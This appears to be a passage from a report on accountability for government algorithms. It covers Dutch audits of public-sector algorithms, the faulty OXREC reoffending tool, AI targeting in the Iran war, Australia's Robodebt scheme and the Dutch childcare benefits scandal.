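The Netherlands Court of Audit first used the framework to judge particular algorithms in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). It chose nine algorithms in current use, looking for a large impact on citizens and businesses, a high risk of irresponsible use, and a mix of algorithm types and policy areas. Because the auditors selected for risk, the results don't show how good Dutch government algorithms are on average.

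| What the algorithm does | Organisation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses whether people are medically fit to drive | Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Passed |
| Matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations | Central Judicial Collection Agency | Passed |
| Checks whether benefit payments are in order | Benefits Intelligence Agency | Passed |
| Checks the quality of passport photographs | National Office for Identity Data | Failed: could not verify the results, and had not agreed who was responsible for what |
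| Checks whether foreign nationals are already registered | Directorate-General for Migration | Failed: had not agreed with its contractor who was responsible for what |
| Forecasts where and when crime is likely | Police | Failed: did not check for bias |
| Helps award housing benefit | Benefits department of the tax administration | Failed: weak IT controls |
| Helps decide on COVID-19 support for businesses | Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Failed: weak IT controls |
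| Assesses state pension applications | Social Insurance Bank | Failed: weak IT controls |

None of the six organisations that failed knew which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Someone with access could alter a rule or corrupt the data, and thousands of people might get the wrong benefit before anyone noticed. The audit did not find that this had happened. A failure meant that an organisation was running a risk, which is less serious than harming people but still hard to excuse when the system affects whether people can pay their rent.

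The passport software could also have done harm that was hard to notice. If it had rejected photographs of dark-skinned applicants more often than those of other applicants, each rejected applicant would have thought her photograph was bad, and only someone who compared the rejection rates would have noticed the pattern. The office had outsourced the software and could not independently verify that it worked correctly.

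When the Netherlands Court of Audit announced the results, it named the three systems that had passed. One of them helps decide whether people may drive, so an agency could meet the standard even when the stakes were high.

The State Secretary for Digitisation immediately promised to work with the organisations on their shortcomings and to tell parliament before the summer about any further measures. The police and the migration service were less cooperative, and the auditors called their responses "particularly worrying" because they seemed to conflict with her intentions. The auditors could only urge the responsible minister to press both organisations.

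The auditors also warned that switching off an algorithm has risks. The Social Insurance Bank had stopped using one that assessed applications for personal budgets. Its staff then had to do more by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

### Counting the government's AI

Two years later, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked a broader set of questions across 70 government organisations and published the answers in *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024). The organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using, were testing or had used in the past. They had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of these. For 35% of the systems in use, they did not know whether the system was meeting expectations, sometimes because nobody had set goals for it.

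Only 5% of the 433 systems, about 22, were in the algorithm register. That is a slightly unfair measure, because 167 of the systems were experiments and the organisations had already ended another 141. But even if all 22 registered systems were among the remaining 125, the public could look up fewer than one in five of those.

The survey also supports the worry about agencies rating their own systems. The organisations classified most of their AI as minimal risk. Many of these ratings are probably right, because about two-thirds of the systems mainly helped with internal work such as transcribing speech. But Ewout Irrgang, the Court of Audit's vice-president, pointed out that organisations have an incentive to choose the lowest category because it frees them from requirements. He wanted some outside oversight of the ratings. The auditors did not test the systems in this survey, so its findings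 depend on the organisations having answered accurately.

### The probation service's wrong formulas

In February 2026, Dutch inspectors reported a case in which self-assessment had failed badly. The probation service, which advises prosecutors and judges about suspects and offenders, uses a tool called OXREC to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. OXREC bases its estimate on a few facts about the person, such as age, sex and criminal record, and staff combine the result with their own judgement. The service uses the tool in about 44,000 cases a year, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026).

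The service had swapped the formulas for suspects and convicted people. The software also mishandled drug use and left out serious psychological problems. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), a report by the inspectorate for justice and security, found that the tool had had these faults since its introduction in 2018. Using computer simulations, the inspectors estimated that the correct software would have put about 21% of cases in a different risk category, usually a higher one. If that share held for all 44,000 cases a year, the tool put about 9,000 of them in the wrong category.

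DutchNews.nl reported that the system was wrong 20% of the time, but the inspectors' figure only compares the faulty software with the intended version. Even the intended version may predict badly, because its formulas came from old data about Swedish prisoners. The harm is also unknown, because the inspectors did not study how much the scores had influenced the service's advice or the courts' decisions. The service's director could not rule out that some people had left prison too early or received longer sentences, though she thought it very unlikely.

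Several safeguards had failed before the inspectors arrived. The service had not done the data protection impact assessment the law requires, and nobody was clearly in charge of validating the tool. Staff were supposed to provide a human check, but an internal podcast told them their judgement without OXREC was no better than a coin toss. Professor Gijs van Dijck had warned in 2020 that the tool might lead to ethnic profiling. The service decided the tool did not discriminate and took no further steps.

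OXREC was also missing from the algorithm register, but an entry probably wouldn't have exposed the swapped formulas. The formulas were already public, and the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid described how they work as fairly simple and transparent. The mistake was in the software that applied them, so somebody had to examine that software and compare its results with the formulas' correct results to find it.

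A register might have helped more with the charge of discrimination, because more people would have known that OXREC uses a person's neighbourhood and income. The inspectors said that both could disadvantage people with a migration background and that the service had not taken the precautions needed to use them lawfully. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament, the responsible state secretary was more guarded, saying that using these factors can be justified under strict conditions and that the probation service was investigating.

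It isn't settled whether OXREC is AI. The inspectors consider it a high-risk AI system under the European Union's AI Act. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* ("What falls under the AI Act?"), by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, uses OXREC to explore where ordinary statistics ends and AI begins. A register that covers only AI could leave out tools like OXREC, which caused harm with a fairly simple formula.

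### Bad practice or a rare check?

Critics of government can cite many failures from these reports. Dutch agencies ran six risky algorithms without knowing who had access to them, and the probation service used the wrong formulas for about seven years. Defenders can reply that we know about these failures only because public bodies investigated and published what they found.

In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the critics are talking about the error rate and the defenders about the chance that errors are exposed. The audits are strong evidence that government practice was often poor, but weak evidence that it was worse than business practice, because nobody has put nine risky algorithms from insurers, lenders and employers through the same test and published the results. Some companies do face close inspection, but bank supervisors, for example, keep most of their findings confidential.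 An insurer that had swapped two formulas in 2018 might have quietly corrected the mistake or might still be making it, and its customers would probably not know.

Exposing a fault makes government use of AI safer only if someone fixes it. The Dutch record on this is mixed. After the inspectors told the probation service about their first findings in July 2025, it began correcting the software and writing the missing assessments. The inspectors wanted the service to suspend the tool if it could not fix the faults quickly. The service objected that this would seriously disrupt its work, but by February 2026 it had stopped using the tool.

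Other agencies have been slower. The Dutch benefits agency uses an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so it can offer them help before they get into debt. More than 1,800 parents had accepted help by June 2024, and the agency had found most of them through the algorithm. In May 2025 the Court of Audit warned that agency staff looking for abuse could read the notes of parents' conversations with their helpers. The agency was still using the algorithm in December 2026 and had not registered it, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026). Stopping the algorithm would take help away from parents who need it, but the agency could at least have published a register entry.

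The auditors seem better at finding faults than at getting agencies to fix them. They also examine few systems. The probation investigation was the inspectorate's first into algorithms, and within months inspectors found faults that the service had missed for years. They would very likely find more if they inspected more systems.

### Policing, intelligence and war

Registers and audits both work less well where governments keep secrets. The EU's AI Act requires a public database of high-risk AI, but puts systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a section the public can't see. Peljto and colleagues note that the early Amsterdam and Helsinki registers left out predictive policing and welfare fraud detection. These are some of the uses where mistakes can do the most damage.

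Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If a police force published exactly what its software looks for, criminals could avoid detection, and the Court of Audit accepted in 2021 that transparency might encourage fraud. But a government can usually keep the details secret without hiding the whole system. For example, the 2022 audit reported that the Dutch police did not check their crime forecasts for bias, which was useful for citizens to know and would not help criminals avoid the police.

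Auditors can therefore go further than registers, but they also have limits. The Court of Audit's 2024 survey left out military AI and the intelligence agencies, according to NL Times (2024). The people affected in these fields may also be foreigners, who cannot vote the government out and will struggle to take it to court.

Outsiders may learn little even after a disaster, as the US-Israeli war on Iran shows. The war began on 28 February 2026. The American military used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began.

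The role of AI in the strike is disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, The Next Web reported.

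Each explanation would call for a different fix. If the intelligence was old, the military needs to update its records before it selects targets. If officers ignored warnings, it needs to change who can stop a strike. If they trusted the software too much, it may need to slow down so that people have time to check each target. The Pentagon may already know which of these went wrong and may have corrected it, but the public cannot tell without the findings.

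## Robodebt: how an unlawful scheme survived its checks

Robodebt got far more scrutiny than most government software. Before it began, officials warned that it was probably unlawful, and once it was running, journalists, an ombudsman and a tribunal looked at it. It still lasted from 2015 until November 2019. By then the Australian government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

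Two departments were at the centre of Robodebt. Human Services, which paid benefits through its agency Centrelink, designed the scheme. Social Services was in charge of welfare policy and law, so it was in the best position to object.

### How averaging creates a debt

In Australia, the benefit a person gets depends on what she earns each fortnight. Human Services could see pay records from the tax office, but these covered whole years. The Robodebt software divided a person's yearly pay evenly among the fortnights and compared this average with what she had reported. If the average was higher, the software treated the difference as income she had not reported. Officials called this income averaging, or "smoothing".

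Suppose a simplified benefit pays A$550 a fortnight, and the government withdraws 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$26,000 in all, and claims nothing while she is working. Then her job ends, and she draws the full A$550 in each of the other 13 fortnights. She reports everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging produces a debt anyway:

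- Assumed income: A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight
- Assumed overpayment: (A$1,000 − A$100) × 0.5 = A$450 a fortnight
- Debt: A$450 × 13 fortnights on benefits = A$5,850

Centrelink could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring her bill to A$6,435.

The calculation would be right for somebody who earned A$1,000 every fortnight. But many people on benefits have casual jobs or study for part of the year, so their earnings vary. An expert who advised the later public inquiry pointed out in The Conversation that Australia had amended its welfare law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage part-time and casual work. The scheme was therefore least accurate for people who had taken the kind of work the government encouraged.

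Robodebt used a fixed rule, not machine learning, so like Michigan's MiDAS, it could fall outside the current US federal rules on AI. The software did what its designers intended, so a search for bugs would not have revealed the main problem.

The scheme also moved the burden of proof to recipients. Under the old method, staff asked employers and recipients for evidence before they calculated a debt. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, often with payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. The department had the legal power to demand these documents itself, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out. At times its letters did not include a phone number. If the woman in the example had thrown away her payslips or never opened the letter, she would have owed A$5,850.

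### The lawyers' warning in 2014

Human Services officials had found 866,857 mismatches between tax records and reported income over three financial years, but had enough staff for only about 30,000 full reviews a year. Automatic calculations would let them pursue the rest. Mark Withnell, the manager responsible for payment integrity, thought this could save nearly A$1 billion over four years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and testimony.

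The officials had reason to be cautious, because their own analysis showed that averaging made debts about 13% higher. They discussed inaccurate debts with the department's lawyers, and the consensus was that internal reviews and appeals would deal with the risk. Those checks would start only after people had received the bills.

Social Services noticed the legal problem quickly. In November 2014 David Mason, a policy official there, wrote in an email that averaging did not comply with the law, which required a fortnightly assessment. He couldn't see how the government would defend such debts in court, and warned that the department could not let one "reach a tribunal". In December a departmental lawyer gave formal advice that was much milder but still raised a serious problem, that averaged debts "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework".

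Neither man could stop another department's project, so the advice would help only if somebody passed it on. One Social Services official thought the proposal was laughable and another said it made him want to swear, but they kept these views from their colleagues in Human Services. The formal advice arrived around the Christmas shutdown, and nobody told Human Services about it before the holidays.

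In January 2015, Human Services asked its own lawyers for advice on three questions about sending people online notices and applying the results automatically. The lawyers answered those questions, but nobody had asked them whether averaging was lawful.

### The Cabinet submission of 2015

Scott Morrison became Minister for Social Services in December 2014 and asked for ways to protect the integrity of welfare spending. Human Services put averaging first on its list. A draft brief in January estimated that it would save A$1.2 billion, more than enough to pay for all the other proposals. The brief also warned that the scheme would need a change in policy and possibly in the law. In February Morrison authorised the two departments to develop the scheme.

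The version that went to ministers in March mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. While officials were preparing it, Withnell told two people at Social Services that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew it would. This removed their main reason to object. On 25 March the Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the package containing the scheme, which was one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio.

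The committee had more power than any other check before the launch. It could have refused to fund the scheme or insisted on new legislation. But it relied on the departments to tell it what was wrong with their own proposal, and it was unlikely to ask its hardest questions about a measure that promised to save money.

### The press and the Ombudsman

By the end of 2016 the scheme was facing heavy public criticism over wrong debts, and critics were suggesting that averaging might be unlawful. Reporters could embarrass the government but had no power to make it hand over its legal advice. Human Services paused the scheme in January 2017 to fix some of the problems recipients had experienced, then resumed it with averaging still in place.

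The consequences for individuals could be severe. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne who had just finished maternity leave, told a reporter that Centrelink took A$11,500 from her bank account in 2017 without warning. She had already agreed to a payment plan, and she said the loss left her unable to afford medical care for her daughter (Canberra Daily, *Revealed*, 2026).

In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme on his own initiative. He could request documents and publish criticism, but could not order a department to stop. In February his office asked Social Services for any legal advice about averaging. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, left the 2014 advice out of the department's reply.

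When the office asked again, the department did send the 2014 advice. With it the department sent new advice, which a royal commission later found was wrong and resulted from pressure on the lawyer who gave it. The department also claimed that Human Services had since changed how it would use averaging, so the old warning no longer applied. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Wilson knew this explanation was misleading.

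In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating in line with legislation and policy. This finding was probably worse than no investigation, because it gave the department an independent endorsement to show its critics. The deception explains much of the mistake, but the Ombudsman's staff had seen the 2014 warning and could have asked a lawyer outside the two departments whether the explanation made sense.

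### Tribunal rulings that nobody had to follow

People who disputed a debt could eventually appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could overturn decisions by government agencies. Bill Shorten says in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the tribunal made a series of decisions questioning averaging from 2016. Shorten had a political interest in the story because he was a minister in the Labor government that replaced the one responsible for Robodebt. However, Community Legal Centres Australia also describes numerous rulings against the practice.

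The tribunal understood the legal problem, but it could cancel debts only for people who appealed. If the department raised 1,000 averaged debts and ten people appealed and won, it could drop those ten debts and keep collecting the other 990.

The government could also keep the rulings quiet, because first-level decisions became public only if one of the departments appealed, and neither did. The Canberra Times reported the royal commission's finding that Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted that she had never read a significant 2017 ruling that the debts were not legally enforceable, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

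The Federal Court later said the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal, or by appealing so that a court could settle the question. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes this as a lesson for other agencies.

### The consultants and the chief counsel

Human Services also hired the consulting firm PwC in 2017 to help with the scheme's operational problems. PwC had largely finished a report by about June but never delivered it, and the department paid the rest of the fee anyway. A consultant can put problems in writing, but it has no power over its client, and the client usually decides who reads the report.

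The reason for the missing report is in dispute. The royal commission found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, had told PwC not to provide it so that the Ombudsman would not learn the scheme was unlawful. The anti-corruption commission later asked PwC for any record of such an instruction, but the eight documents the firm produced contained none. The anti-corruption commission concluded that Campbell had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

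In 2018 Renee Leon, who had succeeded Campbell as head of the department, asked its chief counsel, Annette Musolino, whether the scheme was legal. Leon had the power to act on a clear warning, but the royal commission found that Musolino dishonestly overstated the case for averaging. The anti-corruption commission cleared Musolino of corrupt conduct too. The scheme continued for another year.

### The Federal Court in 2019

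Deanna Amato, a 33-year-old local government employee, brought the case that finally exposed the legal problem in public. Centrelink had averaged her income to calculate a debt, added a penalty and taken her tax refund. She challenged the debt in the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service.

Unlike the tribunal, a court could rule on averaging in public, and other judges and departments would have to take its ruling seriously. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income.

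The government conceded Amato's case just before the trial. The court's orders of 27 November established that the decision to raise her debt was wrong, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019). Justice Davies found "no probative material" to support the assumption that Amato had earned the same amount every fortnight, according to The Canberra Times.

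The main legal objection was the one Mason had raised five years earlier. Carney (2019) noted in *Robodebt failed its day in court, what now?* that legal experts had also explained it publicly three years before the concession. But this time the government would have had to defend averaging in court, and it seems to have realised it would lose.

### The class action

The law firm Gordon Legal also brought a class action, which the government agreed to settle in 2020. The Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021. The government would pay A$112 million, including legal costs, on top of the refunds it had already promised. The court also declared that debts based only on averaging were invalid, which gave those promises legal force.

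The judge called Robodebt a "massive failure of public administration". He thought ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. He wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually a likelier explanation than a conspiracy.

He might have been less charitable if he had seen everything that emerged later. The claimants' lawyers lacked access to important evidence that the royal commission obtained, partly because the claim was about whether the government owed people money, not what officials had known. Settling spared the claimants the risk of a trial, but it also left much of what had happened undisclosed.

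Few of the claimants could have afforded to sue on their own over a debt of a few thousand dollars. Gordon Legal agreed to charge them nothing if they lost and to cover any of the government's costs that the court ordered them to pay. The judge doubted that anybody else would have funded the case.

### The Royal Commission of 2023

After Labor won the May 2022 election, it set up a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to testify and hand over documents. Catherine Holmes, a former judge, led it. Labor had promised the inquiry during the campaign. This suggests that voters can strengthen accountability by changing the government, because a government is usually more willing to investigate its opponents than itself.

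The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme came too late to stop the scheme, which had ended in 2019, but it revealed the 2014 warnings and how officials had hidden them. Its *Report* (2023) has 56 numbered recommendations and an unnumbered one about Cabinet secrecy, so some sources count 57. The government accepted the 56, at least in principle.

Several of Holmes's recommendations would close specific gaps in the checks. Under them, a budget proposal would have to state whether it needs a change in the law, and officials would attach any legal advice on that question. Departments would have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and the tribunal's replacement would publish important first-level welfare decisions. Holmes also suggested giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

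### Two findings of corruption, no prosecutions

In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, including Morrison, who had since served as prime minister. The commission decided in 2024 to take no action. After complaints, its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A former judge from outside the commission reconsidered the decision, and a deputy commissioner then ran a new investigation.

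The National Anti-Corruption Commission published the results on 11 March 2026. It found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission was not satisfied that Withnell meant to mislead the Cabinet committee, because colleagues may have persuaded him that the scheme didn't need new legislation.

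The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) cleared Morrison, Campbell, Musolino and Catherine Halbert, another Social Services official. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), Morrison welcomed the NACC's findings and said they cleared him of the allegation that he had misled Cabinet.

The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution. Both had made important admissions during its investigation, but the law prevents prosecutors from using that testimony against them. For example, Withnell told the commission that he had always known the proposal involved averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought that without this admission, there would be reasonable doubt about his state of mind. This protection helps investigators find out what happened, but it also makes it harder to punish anyone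 for it.

De Somerville called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising". The commission did publicly name the two officials as corrupt, but nine years or more after they had misled their colleagues and the Ombudsman. A consequence that late may do little to deter an official under pressure now.

### The people and the money

Published counts of victims vary because they cover different groups. The figures in the Federal Court's 2021 summary fit together as follows:

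| Group in the class action | People, approximately |
|---|---|
| Had a debt based on averaging and repaid some or all of it | 381,000 |
| Had a debt based on averaging but repaid nothing | 52,000 |
| Had a debt that staff recalculated, and paid more than they really owed | 13,000 |
| Had a debt based on payslips or other evidence, and got nothing from the settlement | 202,000 |
| Total | 648,000 |

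The first two rows add up to the usual figure of 433,000. The higher total includes people who received a Robodebt notice but whose final debts were based on better evidence. Some of them may have owed money. The government's figure of "more than 500,000 victims", in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, presumably includes some of these people.

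Estimates of the money involved are closer together. The court estimated that the government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion and recovered about A$751 million. An earlier parliamentary inquiry, *Accountability and justice*, put the amount demanded at A$1.73 billion and the amount recovered at almost A$752 million.

There have been two settlements as well as the refunds:

| Payment | Amount |
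|---|---|
| Refunds of averaged debts | About A$751 million |
| First settlement, approved in 2021 | A$112 million, including legal costs |
| Second settlement, agreed in 2025 and approved in June 2026 | A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs |

The Royal Commission led to the second settlement. Gordon Legal went back to court in 2024, arguing that the new evidence made the first deal unfair. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gives the total as A$548.5 million, including costs. Many reports mention only the A$475 million in compensation.

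Victims will not get all of that either, because the plan in the notice gave A$71.25 million to a company that had helped to fund the case, leaving about A$404 million. About 125,000 people registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), so they would get an average of roughly A$3,200 each. Those who choose a fixed payment will probably get less, since the notice proposed between A$350 and A$1,750.

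People in the class action have had to wait for compensation. Gordon Legal expected to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who want an individual assessment, for example because the debt damaged their health, may not be paid until mid-2028 or later. No payment can repair the worst harm. Families told the court about relatives who had killed themselves after receiving a debt notice.

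The scheme also failed financially for the government. It was part of a package meant to save A$1.5 billion over five years, but it cost agencies A$971 million, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. The New Daily puts the total cost above A$2.4 billion. Totals like this can include refunds of money the government should not have taken, so the agencies' costs are a better guide to what the government wasted.

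### Slow accountability, or none?

Public accountability is supposed to prevent harm as well as repair it, and in the case of Robodebt it failed almost completely at prevention. The repair was unusually thorough. A legal challenge helped to stop the scheme, the government returned the money, and an inquiry published evidence that powerful people had tried to hide. Defenders of public accountability can therefore say that it worked in the end.

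The other lesson is that pressure for savings overrode the checks, which is the explanation Holmes favoured. In her preface, reproduced in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission*, she criticised "the lengths to which public servants were prepared to go to oblige ministers". She also found that the Ombudsman, the tribunal and two other oversight bodies had not hindered the scheme at all.

The expected savings explain much of why the scheme survived. An estimate of A$1.2 billion gave Human Services a strong reason to keep averaging incomes and gave ministers a reason not to ask how it worked. But some failures were more ordinary and involved bodies that were not trying to save money, including the Ombudsman. Social Services had no financial reason to keep quiet, and some of its officials thought the idea was terrible, yet the department took weeks to get legal advice and then did not pass it on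 promptly.

Officials also knew that others might examine the scheme. That should have made them more careful, and Mason responded by recommending against it, but Wilson responded to the Ombudsman's questions by hiding the problem. Experiments on accountability have tested when people become more careful and when they only become more defensive. Robodebt shows that the same scheme can produce both reactions.

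Most of the damage came from the delay in stopping the scheme. If the government had abandoned averaging in April 2017, when the Ombudsman reported, the scheme would have lasted about two years instead of more than four. The Dutch childcare benefits affair also took years to correct, so the problem was not unique to Australia.

Part of the delay arose because the government could seize money without going to court. Centrelink could take a tax refund first, and the person who lost it then had to find a lawyer. If the government had needed a court's permission to collect, a judge would probably have seen the flaw in averaging within months.

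## The Dutch childcare benefits affair: a harsh law, a risk model and late correction

Judges don't always stop a harsh government scheme when people challenge it. Dutch parents contested their childcare benefit debts in court for years, but the country's highest administrative court backed the government until October 2019. Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, estimates that the tax administration wrongly treated about 26,000 people as deliberate fraudsters between 2012 and 2018.

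The tax administration's benefits department used a risk model that discriminated against people without Dutch nationality. Many accounts of the affair blame this algorithm, but the department also applied a very harsh law and sometimes treated parents as suspects because of the childcare provider they used. Fixing the model would not have solved either of these problems.

### How a small mistake could cost the whole benefit

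The Dutch government pays part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study. It covers up to 96% for families with low incomes and about a third for those with high incomes. The government pays in advance, based on what parents expect to earn and how much childcare they expect to use. It calculates the correct amount after the year ends, so honest parents can easily end up owing money.

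The debts became ruinous because of how the department applied the law. Article 26 of the act on income-related benefits required it to reclaim overpayments in full and gave it no power to reduce them, according to College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022), a study by the Dutch human rights institute. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the whole benefit could also become an overpayment because of minor faults, such as a missing signature on the childcare contract or parents paying their own share late or incompletely.

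Suppose two families each have €15,000 of childcare costs, and each pays €100 too little of its own share:

| | Low-income family | High-income family |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit received | €14,400 | €5,000 |
| Own share | €600 | €10,000 |
| Amount left unpaid | €100 | €100 |
| Amount the department reclaims | €14,400 | €5,000 |

The low-income family has to repay 144 times what it failed to pay, and almost three times as much as the richer family. So the rule would have hurt poor parents most even if the department had checked everyone equally often.

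Parents who couldn't pay at once could normally ask for a plan based on what they could afford. The department refused this to anyone it had labelled as acting with "intent or gross negligence". It automatically applied that label to parents it considered fraudsters if they owed more than €3,000, without checking their intentions. It could then issue a payment order and take money from their wages or bank accounts, or seize their belongings, and some families lost their homes.

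Parliament had a large part in this. Dutch social security laws usually contain a hardship clause, which lets officials make an exception when a rule would have an unreasonable result. The government left it out of this law, although the Council of State, which reviews bills before parliament votes on them, had advised against doing so and warned of "grave injustices". Lawmakers also knew that parents' estimates would often be wrong, and deliberately left the financial risk with the parents.

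In 2013 the press reported that a criminal gang had brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The government proposed a law with tougher penalties. The state secretary for finance warned that strict rules could hurt innocent people, but most members of parliament wanted them even stricter. Both chambers passed the law unanimously within six months of the debate on the fraud.

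The department also had to recover enough money from suspected fraudsters to pay for its new detection methods. Officials therefore had a reason to reclaim as much as possible, whether or not the suspicions were correct.

### Treating groups of parents as suspects

In 2013 the tax administration set up a special team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, to catch people who organised fraud, such as dishonest owners of childminding agencies. *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes how the team worked.

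A case began with a tip, for example from the police or the municipal health service. A childminder's recorded hours might not add up, or somebody might have logged in to several parents' accounts from the same internet address. Staff then pulled the records of the parents involved, including their nationalities, and summarised them in a short document. Officials discussed the summary at a fortnightly meeting and chose the next step mostly from experience, because they had no fixed policy.

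Even if the tip was right about an agency, it could be wrong about the parents who used it. At a nursery in Almere, half the parents lost their benefit, and almost all of them were of foreign descent, according to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the department for treating 232 families disproportionately harshly.

Staff sometimes searched by nationality alone. In January 2014 they retrieved the records of 6,047 childcare benefit applicants with Ghanaian nationality. The tip behind the search concerned false deductions for charitable gifts on the tax returns of only 120 to 150 people. Investigators suspected that somebody else was organising the false deductions and exploiting these people. The data protection authority could not work out why the tip led to a search of every Ghanaian applicant.

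Amnesty International describes the search as an investigation of all 6,047 people, which may overstate it. Staff found no clear link between nationality and misuse, and the department said it took no further action, though the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could not confirm this. A similar search in February 2014 had clearer consequences. The department found 363 Bulgarian applicants, judged 246 of them risky and decided to send them letters.

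### How the risk model scored parents

The department introduced its risk classification model in 2013, hoping to catch mistakes before they grew into large debts. The model worked like this:

1. Staff trained it on past applications that were known to be correct or incorrect.
2. The training produced a scorecard with a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare. Each indicator was worth a certain number of points.
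3. Every month, the model used the scorecard to give each new or changed application a risk score between 0 and 1. The more an application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher it scored.
4. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores by hand.

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to the department's director, lacking it raised the score but could not produce a high score alone. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it treated Dutch people with a second nationality as Dutch. Bouwmeester writes that a second nationality counted as a risk indicator, but the scorecards contradict this. The confusion is understandable because the fraud team did look up second nationalities.

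It is harder to tell how much nationality mattered. On the May 2018 scorecard, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were nine points apart on nationality, but that gap means little without the points for all the other indicators.

Foreigners can get the benefit only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, which might have justified the department's looking at nationality, but none of the model's indicators checked for lawful residence. The data protection authority concluded that the nationality indicator was unnecessary and discriminatory. The department had already removed it in October 2018, because it no longer helped to predict mistakes.

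Income also mattered, because a separate rule automatically selected large benefit payments for checking. Poorer families get a larger share of their childcare costs back, so such a rule would tend to select them more often than richer families with the same bill.

After a high score, the department could hold back the payment and ask the parent for documents. If an official accepted them, the department paid the benefit, including any arrears. The official could not see which indicators had caused the score, so could not tell the parent why she was under suspicion. Parents who asked what was wrong with their papers often got no answer.

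### How much of the harm the model explains

A high score delayed a payment and led an official to review the parent's papers. The official might then find a small mistake and apply the strict law to it, but the score alone did not create a debt.

The number of checks is another reason to think that the model explains only part of the harm. An employee said that officials checked the 100 highest-scoring applications each month. That would come to 7,200 applications over the six years from 2013 to 2018, far fewer than the 26,000 people whom the department wrongly treated as fraudsters, and some of those applications were presumably fine. The true number of checks may have been higher, because the department also said that it checked practically every application that scored above 0.8.

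Parents could also get into trouble without a high score. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens lists several other checks, including rules that flagged two applications for the same child, year-end reviews, and the fraud team's investigations.

The University of Antwerp blames algorithms for much more of the harm. Its summary of the affair describes one program that cancelled benefits over the slightest mistake and another that stopped payments without review by an official. The second claim doesn't fit the data protection authority's evidence that officials reviewed the applications the risk model selected. The summary makes a better point about bias. If officials had already checked foreigners more often, they would have found more mistakes by foreigners, and a model trained on those cases could wrongly rate foreigners as more likely to make mistakes.

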